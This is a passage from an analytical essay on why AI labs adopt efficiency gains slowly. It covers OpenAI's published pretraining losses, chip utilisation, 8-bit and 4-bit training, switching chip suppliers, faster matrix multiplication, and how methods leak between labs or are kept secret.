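The best evidence of how this works at a rich lab comes from OpenAI, which published the losses of its base models (the models pretraining produces, before any reinforcement learning) on 22 November 2026. Pachocki released the figures to support a proposal for shared safety limits, and acknowledged that they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. The GPT-4.5 team had also treated loss as a better guide than benchmark scores. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that even small improvements in loss can produce disproportionately large changes in what a model can do.

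*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the losses below, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The probabilities follow from those losses.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
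| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

Cotra and Denain, who work at the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the series, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. In their best fit, the slope rises from 0.022 to 0.156 a year in February 2026. That is about a sevenfold acceleration, though METR also gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the fitting method (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

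The slow early trend averages two different periods. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, which would take more than three years at the trend's rate of 0.022 a year. After that, the loss barely moved. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Only the much larger GPT-4.5 did clearly better in that time. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

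The scaling law gives a rough idea of how large the total improvement was. If the loss follows L = E + A·C^(-α), the increase in effective compute between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76 is

((0.91 − E) ÷ (0.76 − E))^(1/α)

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor E or the exponent α for this code, so the table uses exponents that researchers have found for other text and floors chosen for illustration.

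| Assumed floor E | Assumed exponent α | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 37x |
| 0.5 | 0.154 | 19x |
| 0.6 | 0.154 | 73x |

By comparison, the 3x annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated would multiply effective compute by 47 over three and a half years, roughly the time between GPT-4 and the mathematical results. On these assumptions, a lab could have achieved the whole fall without more compute, by adopting better methods at the normal rate. The average speed since GPT-4 is therefore unremarkable, but we still need to explain why so much changed in one year after almost nothing changed for three.

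### Doubts about the measurements

Misleading measurements could be part of the explanation. OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out code is small. This is less of a problem because every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually hard passage affects them all. But the sample could still happen to suit some models better than others.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the series may not correct for this change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If it needed 5% fewer tokens for this code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to about 0.96 with the new tokenizer. An uncorrected change would therefore have hidden some real progress in 2024, making the flat period look flatter. It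 could not have caused the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov attributes to Ord the criticism that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may improve more than their general ability. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a mixture of other material. The three sets of results correlated strongly, which suggests that the choice of text makes little difference.

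This test reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, because models can rank in much the same order on code and on web text even if one company switched heavily towards code in early 2026. Such a switch might lower the loss on OpenAI's code by several hundredths, but that would not mean training had become more efficient. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the dull decisions that may still produce gains.

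Another reason for doubt is that METR's capability index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which each combine many tests into one score, did not accelerate in early 2026. Techkoll reports that METR researchers published a possible explanation on 5 December. They suggest that models differ in how well they use a long answer, for example to reason through a problem before giving a solution. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have relied on it and on reductions in loss to different degrees at different times.

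If this is right, then between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 OpenAI was improving a part of training that the loss doesn't measure. In Ivanov's data on models with public weights, capability rose by 6.9 index points a year at a fixed loss, about half as fast as the best such models improved overall. A lab can therefore neglect pretraining for years and still release better models, so its customers give it little reason to improve pretraining quickly.

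### Was the research ready and waiting?

gw objects that METR's analysis left out the most ordinary explanation, the release of a two-year research backlog. gw's argument relies on a report about failed runs and a remark about a model with the codename Spud, and both originals are more limited than the story built on them.

The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in late 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. SemiAnalysis contrasted this with Google, which had managed such runs on its own chips. The qualification "widely deployed" matters because OpenAI did finish a very large run in that period and released the result as GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than GPT-4. But according to *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for the model as for GPT-4o. OpenAI could therefore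 train a better base model by early 2025, but not one cheap enough for most customers.

In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, Brockman called Spud a new base model and said it contained "maybe two years worth of research that is coming to fruition". He did not say that the research had been finished and waiting. Some of it may have been ready in 2024 and some only weeks before the run. Brockman also said that he had spent most of the past 18 months on the company's chip infrastructure and on helping the teams that build its training software prepare for big runs. This supports the view that engineering was holding OpenAI back, since a company's president is unlikely to spend that long on a minor problem.

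If OpenAI finished the research at a steady rate over two years and all of it waited for Spud, the average result waited one year and the oldest waited two. OpenAI's gap just before Spud would then have been the same as the one already calculated for a two-year wait, which is 9x if efficiency improved 3x a year, or 1.7x at Byrnes's rate. If much of the research was still in progress, the gap was smaller.

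Spud cannot explain the whole acceleration, because the improvement began earlier, with GPT-5.3. Spud, which OpenAI later released as GPT-5.5, had a loss close to that of GPT-4.5, a level the company had reached over a year before. Two years of research may have let OpenAI reach that level with a much smaller model, which would be a large efficiency gain. But the published chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP. Without that version, outsiders can't tell how much compute Spud saved.

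The loss kept falling after Spud. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud and GPT-6.2, and METR's trend line falls by about 0.07 over that period. gw suggests that OpenAI had a lot of compute it had not been able to use for pretraining, and that it trained a few larger models in quick succession once the software worked. The largest runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so these runs may have overlapped.

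Under the assumptions in the table above, a fall from 0.83 to 0.76 takes 5 to 11 times as much effective compute. A company with newly built clusters could plausibly provide much of this just by using more chips. In that case, part of the acceleration was not an efficiency gain. But engineering still caused the delay, because OpenAI was paying for compute that it couldn't yet use for a larger pretraining run.

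### Why a lab might leave pretraining alone

OpenAI also had good reason to focus on reinforcement learning and other training after the base model, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues brought better returns at the time. Meanwhile, OpenAI's projected compute budget for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

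The news site Transformer adds that companies did not have enough compute to train much larger base models, serve their customers and run experiments at once. They also had too few chips in one place to do a very large run efficiently.

On this account, a well-run company can leave pretraining gains unused for two or three years. Its managers know about the gains but have a more valuable use for the same people and chips. Competition does not shorten this kind of delay and may lengthen it, just as it left OpenAI less time to apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5.

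It is also possible that OpenAI adopted many of the gains straight away and used them to make its models cheaper. It charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in 2023 and $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024. Cheaper chips and thinner margins probably explain some of the difference, but a sixfold cut in 14 months would be hard to achieve without a more efficient model. If a company uses every gain this way, its loss curve will be flat even though it has no backlog, and its loss will fall quickly once it uses the gains to make better models instead. The published series fits both this explanation and gw's, but the training FLOP for each model would distinguish them.

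New discoveries in 2026, perhaps made with the help of AI systems, would also explain the steep fall. The methods would not have existed during the flat years, so labs could not have adopted them earlier. This fits the view that labs quickly adopt what they find, but it does not explain the flat years, when public research kept producing better methods.

### A comparison with Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

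Anthropic's steady progress shows that a frontier lab could improve its pretraining during the years when OpenAI's loss hardly changed. OpenAI's flat period must therefore have come from something particular to the company, such as failed runs, different priorities or a preference for cheaper models, rather than from a general lack of usable methods. But if Anthropic's loss did begin falling faster in 2026, OpenAI's own history can't be the full explanation. Both companies may have benefited from new chips, larger clusters or AI assistance at about the same time.

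Anthropic seems to have been slow in a different part of training. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, looks at how fast each company's best models rose on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that this may be the same improvement arriving a year later.

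Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of Anthropic's acceleration, since Kaplan says it greatly increased the company's capability scores while barely changing loss. But the data are sparse and noisy, and many people attribute the acceleration to coding agents that helped with Anthropic's research. The basic idea behind this use of reinforcement learning was not secret during that year. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and Anthropic released one the following February. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic needed about five months to produce a working version and most of another year to get the full benefit.

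## Cheaper chips, lower precision and faster arithmetic

Anthropic could adopt reinforcement learning with the chips it already had, but a hardware improvement requires a supplier to design a chip, a factory to make it, and engineers to write software for it. Labs can speed up these steps only by paying more, so hardware is a hard test of the view that competition closes gaps quickly. The test is also fairly clear, because outsiders can use chips' published peak speeds and launch dates to work out how much a lab stood to gain and roughly how long it waited.

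### Utilisation and its ceiling

A lab can calculate a run's utilisation from the speed at which it processes text:

utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second)

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), training takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter, plus an amount for attention that grows with the length of the text. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition used to produce a prediction. The other four come from working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust it.

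DeepSeek published enough detail about its V3 model to calculate how much of its chips' peak speed training used. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips processed about 273 billion tokens a day, or 3.16 million a second, and that each token took about 250 billion FLOP. That makes 7.9e17 FLOP per second. The chips' combined peak was 2.03e18, so utilisation was 39%. Another convention gives 44% because it also counts attention between each token and later tokens, which the model is not allowed to use.

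The table shows values for other large runs. The first three come from Google's 2022 report on its PaLM model, and the fourth comes from Meta's Llama 3 report. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a much smaller project, which used up to 512 chips. The latest figures come from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a 501-billion-parameter model that the company Reflection released in November. The last column is 1 divided by the utilisation.

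| Model | Year | Chips | Utilisation | Most that 100% could yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Nvidia V100 | 21% | 4.7x |
| Gopher | 2021 | Google TPU v3 | 33% | 3.1x |
| PaLM | 2022 | Google TPU v4 | 46% | 2.2x |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | Nvidia H100 | 38–43% | 2.3–2.6x |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Nvidia H800 | 39% | 2.6x |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | Up to 512 GPUs | 21% | 4.8x |
| Beam | 2026 | Nvidia B300 | 21%, or 18% with restarts | 4.8–5.6x |

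A run at 40% of peak therefore can't gain more than 2.5x, however good its engineers are. The limit may be even lower, because some chips never reach their advertised speed. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that Nvidia's L40S reached only three quarters of its official peak on one large matrix multiplication, the kind of work that suits it best. On such a chip, a run at 40% could gain at most 1.9x.

Memory is one reason utilisation stays low. An H100 can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one 16-bit number from its main memory. Large matrix multiplications use each number hundreds of times, so the arithmetic units stay busy, but simpler steps use each number only once or twice. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that a chip can look fully occupied during such steps while its utilisation drops.

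Communication takes more time as clusters grow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that sharing a model's parameters among 64 chips adds 10% to 15% of overhead. Splitting the layers into four stages, each on different chips, leaves chips idle for another 15% to 25% of the time while they wait for the previous stage. A careless choice of machines within a 512-chip cluster can make training two to three times slower. DeepSeek overlapped most of its communication with calculation, but this meant reserving up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. Its chips still spent about 2.1 seconds of every 19.9-second training step waiting.

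Failures account for some of the rest. Restarts lowered Beam's average by about a seventh, from 21% to 18%. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly about every three hours.

Labs can monitor their own utilisation constantly, and they know that raising it from 40% to 44% would save about $91 million on a $1 billion run. If competition closes any gap quickly, it should close this one, yet published figures show no steady rise in utilisation over six years, probably because chips have sped up faster than the memory and networks that supply them with data. If Reflection measured utilisation against the B300's 16-bit peak, which is about 2.5 times the H800's, Beam's training run achieved only about a third more calculation per chip than DeepSeek's. Engineers have worked hard to keep utilisation from falling, so the remaining gap is weak evidence that labs have neglected the problem.

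Larger gaps may remain outside pretraining. EngGPT2's utilisation fell to about 8% in a middle stage of training and stayed well below 10% after that. At 8%, higher utilisation could speed up training by at most 12.5x. In reinforcement learning, the model writes long answers one token at a time, which takes a lot of memory traffic and little arithmetic. Frontier labs surely do better than a project of this size, but they have also moved a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning.

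### Fewer bits per number

A lab can also raise the peak itself by storing numbers in fewer bits. A 16-bit format has 65,536 possible patterns, an 8-bit format has 256, and a 4-bit format has 16. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so chips multiply them faster. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. They multiply 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit numbers on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300.

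Lower precision makes the arithmetic less accurate. Nvidia's 4-bit numbers can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negatives of these. To represent other values, the software divides each block of 16 numbers by a shared scale that turns the largest into 6. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, the scale is 0.005, and a neighbour of 0.011 becomes 2.2, rounds to 2, and comes back as 0.010. An unusually large value can erase much smaller ones in its block. If this block also contained the number 3, the scale would be 0.5, and both 0.03 and 0.011 would round to zero.

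Training as a whole speeds up by less than matrix multiplication does, because the other work takes as long as before. The table uses two assumed values, 70% and 90%, for the share of time that matrix multiplication takes up in a 16-bit run.

| Format | Speedup if multiplication takes 70% of the time | If it takes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.5x | 1.8x |
| 4-bit on GB200 | 2.1x | 3.1x |
| 4-bit on GB300 | 2.4x | 4.0x |
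| 4-bit on GB300, with 15% of the multiplication left in 16-bit | 2.0x | 2.8x |

The last row is the most realistic for 4-bit training, since Nvidia found that training fails if every layer uses the format. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit would then speed up training by about 1.3x or 1.5x. Precision can't fall much further, because four bits can be halved only twice, to two bits and then one.

### DeepSeek's 8-bit method

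Nvidia's H100 offered fast 8-bit arithmetic from late 2022, but ordinary 8-bit methods caused two problems at large scale. A few very large values made the scaling unsuitable for all the others, and the chip was not precise enough when adding the thousands of products in a matrix multiplication. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the H800 kept only about 14 bits of the running total, and the error reached nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products.

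DeepSeek handled the large values by giving each group of 128 intermediate results, and each 128-by-128 block of parameters, its own scale. To make the sums more precise, its software moved the running total to a different part of the chip after every 128 products and continued the addition there in 32 bits. Two groups of threads took turns, so one could multiply while the other moved its total.

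DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for nearly all the large multiplications, both when making predictions and when working backwards from the errors. It kept attention, the output layer, the part that chooses experts and a master copy of the parameters in 16 or 32 bits. Before the final run, it compared this method with 16-bit training on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. After roughly a trillion tokens, the losses differed by less than 0.25%.

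No large model with public weights had been trained with 8-bit arithmetic before V3, according to Zhao and colleagues. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) says DeepSeek's custom software suggests that earlier methods were not stable enough to save money. If so, nobody yet knew how to use the chip's 8-bit format well during those two years, and labs were not ignoring a finished improvement. But the start-up Inflection AI said in November 2023 that it had trained Inflection-2 with 8-bit arithmetic, using 5,000 H100s and about 1e25 FLOP. It did not publish its method or how much it saved. Meta still used 16-bit arithmetic for Llama 3 in 2024 and moved to 8-bit for its largest Llama 4 model in 2025.

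### From 8 bits to 4

Nvidia's Blackwell chips reached customers around the end of 2024. By September 2025 Nvidia had trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. The method spreads unusually large values across their neighbours before rounding. It also rounds some numbers up or down at random, with 2.2 becoming 2 four times in five and 3 otherwise, so that the errors average out.

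The 4-bit model's final loss was slightly more than 1.5% higher than an 8-bit version's. Scores on most tests were about the same, though the programming average fell from 59.5 to 56.7. If loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05 and has no floor, a lab would need about 35% more compute to make up a 1.5% difference. With the larger exponent and the floor of 1.69 from the earlier example, it would need about 80% more. Either increase could cancel a 1.3x speedup, so a lab that stayed with 8-bit training in 2025 may have made the right choice. Nvidia found that switching to 16-bit arithmetic near the end of a run recovers much of the loss.

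Larger runs followed. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters and a pretraining collection of 25 trillion tokens. Two months later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) described a 550-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens. This model uses 55 billion parameters for each token, so its pretraining took about 6.6e24 FLOP, nine times as much as the 12-billion-parameter model. To measure how much the 4-bit format raised the loss, Nvidia's team copied the unfinished model at three points and trained the copies in 16-bit for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than that of the copies. On the same two assumptions, an increase of that size is equivalent to losing 8% to 18% of compute, so the speedup is still worthwhile.

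Ultra's training became unstable near the end, and 4-bit arithmetic was an obvious possible cause. Nvidia had to pay for extra training to test this. A copy trained in 16-bit became unstable in the same way, which ruled out 4-bit arithmetic as the cause.

Small tests are misleading here too. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several 4-bit methods on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. Weaker methods often looked better at first, and the ranking did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens. Earlier work had suggested that a close variant of the paper's best method could do without any high-precision layers, but without them the 8-billion-parameter model broke down after 300 billion tokens. Training to that point costs about $30,000 at the prices used earlier, which is a lot for a university group but almost nothing for a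 frontier lab. A frontier lab could have found the same problem as soon as it had the chips.

| Format | Chips reached customers | First known large run | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Late 2022 | Inflection-2, November 2023; DeepSeek-V3, December 2024, with a published method | 1 to 2 years |
| 4-bit | Around the end of 2024 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | About 18 months |

Closed labs may have adopted both formats earlier without saying so. Nvidia also had a motive its customers lack, since a working 4-bit method makes its newest chips more valuable to every buyer. Still, both formats took longer than the Muon optimiser to reach large training runs, and their gains were similar or smaller.

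Lower precision also makes utilisation figures harder to compare. DeepSeek measured the utilisation of its 8-bit run against the 16-bit peak. Measured against the 8-bit peak, it would have been about 20%. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that the utilisation of a 4-bit run can exceed 100% when measured against the 16-bit peak.

### Buying from another chip maker

Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it sells its products for about four times what they cost to make. Labs could avoid some of that margin by using Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or AMD's GPUs. Amazon said in December 2024 that its Trainium2 servers offered 30% to 40% better value than the Nvidia-based servers it was then renting out, though it had an interest in making Trainium2 look good.

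Weaker software can cancel most of the saving from a cheaper chip. Suppose Nvidia's chips make up 60% of the cost of a cluster, and a rival sells an equally fast chip for half the price. The cluster then costs 30% less, so a lab gets 1.4x as much computing per dollar. But if the lab's engineers reach 40% utilisation on Nvidia's chips and only 30% on the rival's, the gain shrinks to 1.07x. Nvidia has been developing CUDA, its programming system, since the mid-2000s, and researchers usually write and test new methods on it first.

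Using several kinds of chip also creates new faults. Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, said in September 2025 that faults in the compiler for Google's TPUs had sometimes made Claude drop the most likely next word. One fault arose because some steps ran in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit. A switch to another company's chips can also fail altogether. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei but went back to Nvidia's after repeated failures, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

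Labs have switched chips anyway. Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's chips in September 2023, and Amazon opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for it in October 2025. That same month, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. OpenAI ordered six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, the first due in the second half of 2026. It also agreed with Broadcom to install ten gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips by the end of 2029.

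These orders show that labs respond to high prices, but the response has been slow for a saving of perhaps 1.4x. It took two years to get from Anthropic's first agreement with Amazon to a cluster of that size, and OpenAI's plan with Broadcom runs for four years. Google had trained PaLM on its own chips by 2022, so the alternative was already known and proven.

Existing chips are a smaller obstacle to switching suppliers than they seem. A lab that has paid for Nvidia's chips, or signed a contract for several years, will keep using them even if a rival's are cheaper. But if its stock of chips triples every year, two-thirds of them are less than a year old, so a decision about new orders soon affects most of the stock.

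Limited chip supply is harder to overcome. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in quantity, and advanced packaging to join that memory to the processor. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of this packaging and also makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so a lab that switches from Nvidia still depends on many of the same factories. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already reserved all the memory it would make in 2026. When factories have no spare capacity, a lab with a better chip design cannot quickly replace its old chips, much as the efficient textile firms near Mumbai could not quickly take business from the inefficient ones.

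### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the important methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them badly. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two ordinary processors and four graphics chips, a type developed for video games.

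Poor hardware fit can hide a good idea. Suppose a new kind of model needs a third of the FLOP that a Transformer needs, but runs at 10% utilisation because no chip suits it, while the Transformer runs at 40%. By the cost formula, the new model costs a third more to train. Every lab would test it and reasonably reject it, and competition would make them reject it faster. The idea could still be better on a chip designed for it, but nobody will design that chip while the method is unused.

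DeepSeek provides a small example of this. Zhao and colleagues devised an 8-bit format that spaces numbers on a logarithmic scale, to compress data sent between chips. It gave better accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats in models with about 7 billion parameters. But current chips are slow at logarithms, and converting the numbers could make communication take 50% to 100% longer, so DeepSeek did not use the format. The company also designed V3 to suit its chips. Links between machines were about four times slower than links inside them, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

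Chips change to suit new methods. Blackwell handles scales for small blocks of numbers in hardware, which DeepSeek had to do in software on the H800. But a new design takes years, and manufacturers build it around the methods their customers already use. So when several labs test an idea on the same kind of chip and reject it, their results are not independent evidence against it.

### A faster way to multiply matrices

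Some shortcuts reduce the arithmetic itself. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n^3 operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 blocks with seven multiplications instead of eight, and repeating the method inside each block reduces the total to about n^2.81. Decades of further work lowered the exponent to about 2.37.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof, produced by its AI, that lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to 9/4, or 2.25. In November it released a proof that no method can reach a lower exponent, and formalised that result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The October proof did not spell out an algorithm, but *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon provided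 explicit ones.

The exponent in n^2.25 describes only how the number of operations grows with n. The actual number is n^2.25 multiplied by a constant. For n = 10,000, n^3 is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, so a constant of 1,000 would cancel out the thousandfold saving. If the constant were a million, the method would only match the n^3 method at n = 100 million, where each matrix would fill 20 petabytes in a 16-bit format, compared with the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100.

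Pass calls the constants "enormous". The method combines polynomial multiplications so that c of them give the results of c + 2, and the exponent approaches 9/4 only as c grows. By Pass's formula, the exponent's limit is about 2.37 for c = 10 and 2.26 for c = 100, and getting close to either takes many more rounds of the same construction. Maier (2026) concludes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the result would not change practical computing.

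Memory would limit the benefit even if the constant were small. At n = 10,000, an H100 running at its peak takes about 2 milliseconds to multiply two matrices the ordinary way. Reading the matrices and writing the answer takes about 0.18 milliseconds. If the arithmetic took no time, the multiplication would be only about 11 times faster, and the whole training run would speed up by much less.

The practical implementations use much older and simpler methods. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses between ordinary multiplication and methods like Strassen's. One round of Strassen's method saves an eighth of the multiplications but requires extra additions. A simple program also writes the intermediate results to memory and reads them back, which can take longer than the saved multiplications would have. The best version depends on the chip, the number format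 and the shape of the matrices, and the team estimates there are millions of combinations. Their system generates the code automatically and keeps more of the intermediate results on the chip.

It was 7.6% to 17.9% faster than the manufacturers' libraries on two Nvidia chips and several ordinary processors. In tests on whole models, it sped up the processing of prompts by 11% to 18%, but those tests did not cover training, where the extra additions in Strassen's method could make rounding errors worse. The team published these results 57 years after Strassen's paper. Labs had a reason to wait, because for most of that time the method would have slowed their chips down. They had no such reason to wait for faster ordinary multiplication, yet *CUDA-L2* (2025) reports that AI-written code beat Nvidia's tuned library by 11.4% on the A100, a chip that had then been on sale for five years.

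## Copying, secrecy and who profits from an improvement

Nvidia published its 4-bit training method, which makes its chips more valuable to every customer. A frontier lab has less reason to share its methods, because the companies best able to use them are its rivals. When a method spreads anyway, rivals catch up in efficiency, but the lab that found it earns less from it. Labs then have less reason to fund the search for new methods, so more methods may stay undiscovered.

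### What the finder keeps

Suppose four labs each spend $1 billion a year on final runs, and one finds a 2x gain that will stay useful for three years. The finder keeps its saving of $500 million a year as profit until its rivals copy the method. After that, competition forces all four to pass their savings on to customers. The last column uses an assumed search cost of $50 million, as in the earlier example.

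| Time until rivals copy | What the finder keeps | Saving across all four labs in three years | Chance of success at which the search breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $167 million | $5.5 billion | 30% |
| 1 year | $500 million | $4.5 billion | 10% |
| Never | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 3% |

Fast copying more than triples the total saving from a method that somebody has already found, but it stops labs from funding some worthwhile searches for new ones. A lab that cares only about profit would turn down a search with a 20% chance of success if rivals could copy the result in four months, even though the search would be worth about $1.1 billion to the labs and their customers together.

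Economists have measured this difference in other industries. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), estimated that research by American companies returned about 55% a year to society and 21% to the companies that paid for it. Companies in their data still did a great deal of research. This suggests that companies with weak private rewards will do some searching, but too little, especially for expensive and uncertain methods.

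### How methods get out

Some labs publish their techniques. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists more than ten from DeepSeek and Moonshot, including ways to balance work among experts and to compress what a model stores about earlier text. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released seven months after DeepSeek-V3, used much the same design, with 384 experts per layer instead of 256.

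Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, and California law makes most non-compete agreements unenforceable. They aren't allowed to take documents or code, but they remember which experiments failed, which alone can save a new employer months of work. Gossip between researchers has a similar effect.

A lab can also learn a lot just from seeing a rival succeed. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which a second runner broke within seven weeks of the first. Before anyone succeeds, a $50 million project with a 10% chance of working costs an average of $500 million per success. If a rival's success raises the chance to 70%, that cost falls to about $71 million, even if the rival reveals nothing about its method.

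A small academic team set out to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, when DeepMind had described only the outline of its design. Within seven months, the team had a program that scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Epoch AI estimates that the team's program used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

### How labs keep methods in

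Secrecy is the main defence against copying. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a similar statement about Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose abilities rose unusually fast. Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify but called the details "research-sensitive".

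Labs also limit what rivals can learn from their products. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and cited competitive advantage as one reason. Without that text, a rival could train on o1's answers but not on the steps that led to them. A lab can reveal even less by offering its best model only to selected customers or keeping it in-house.

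These defences slow the copying of details much more than the copying of general ideas. They also reduce revenue, since customers can't pay for a model that only its developer can use.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference through efficiency. It considered three ways: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it raises efficiency more for the company with less compute than for the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the leader still has about ten times the effective compute.

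Scarce compute does push a lab to invent. Epoch AI suggests that poorer labs try risky ideas that might save a great deal, while frontier labs keep to proven recipes because they would lose more from a failure. In the earlier calculation, the acceptable risk for a given gain did not depend on the size of the run, but this assumed that a lab wants the best result on average. A lab with a tenth of the compute will stay behind if it uses the same recipe as everyone else. A method with a 10% chance of a 10x gain and a 90% chance of ruining the run is no better than the old recipe on average, but it gives this lab its only chance of matching the leader, which has nothing similar to gain from the gamble.

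However, richer labs can test many more ideas, and at larger scales. At the prices used earlier, $1 billion buys about 45 test runs of 1e25 FLOP, and $100 million buys four or five. Methods that help more in larger runs also favour the labs that can afford them. Richer labs pay better too. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a ratio of about two to one after adjusting for living costs.

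Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It concludes that poorer labs probably don't invent faster than richer ones, and that the opposite is more likely. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of those ideas may not have needed much compute to discover.

Copying may not close the gap either, because leaders copy too. Frontier labs read DeepSeek's papers and hire from universities and smaller companies. A copier also has to run its own training after it learns of a method. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not replaced their own research.

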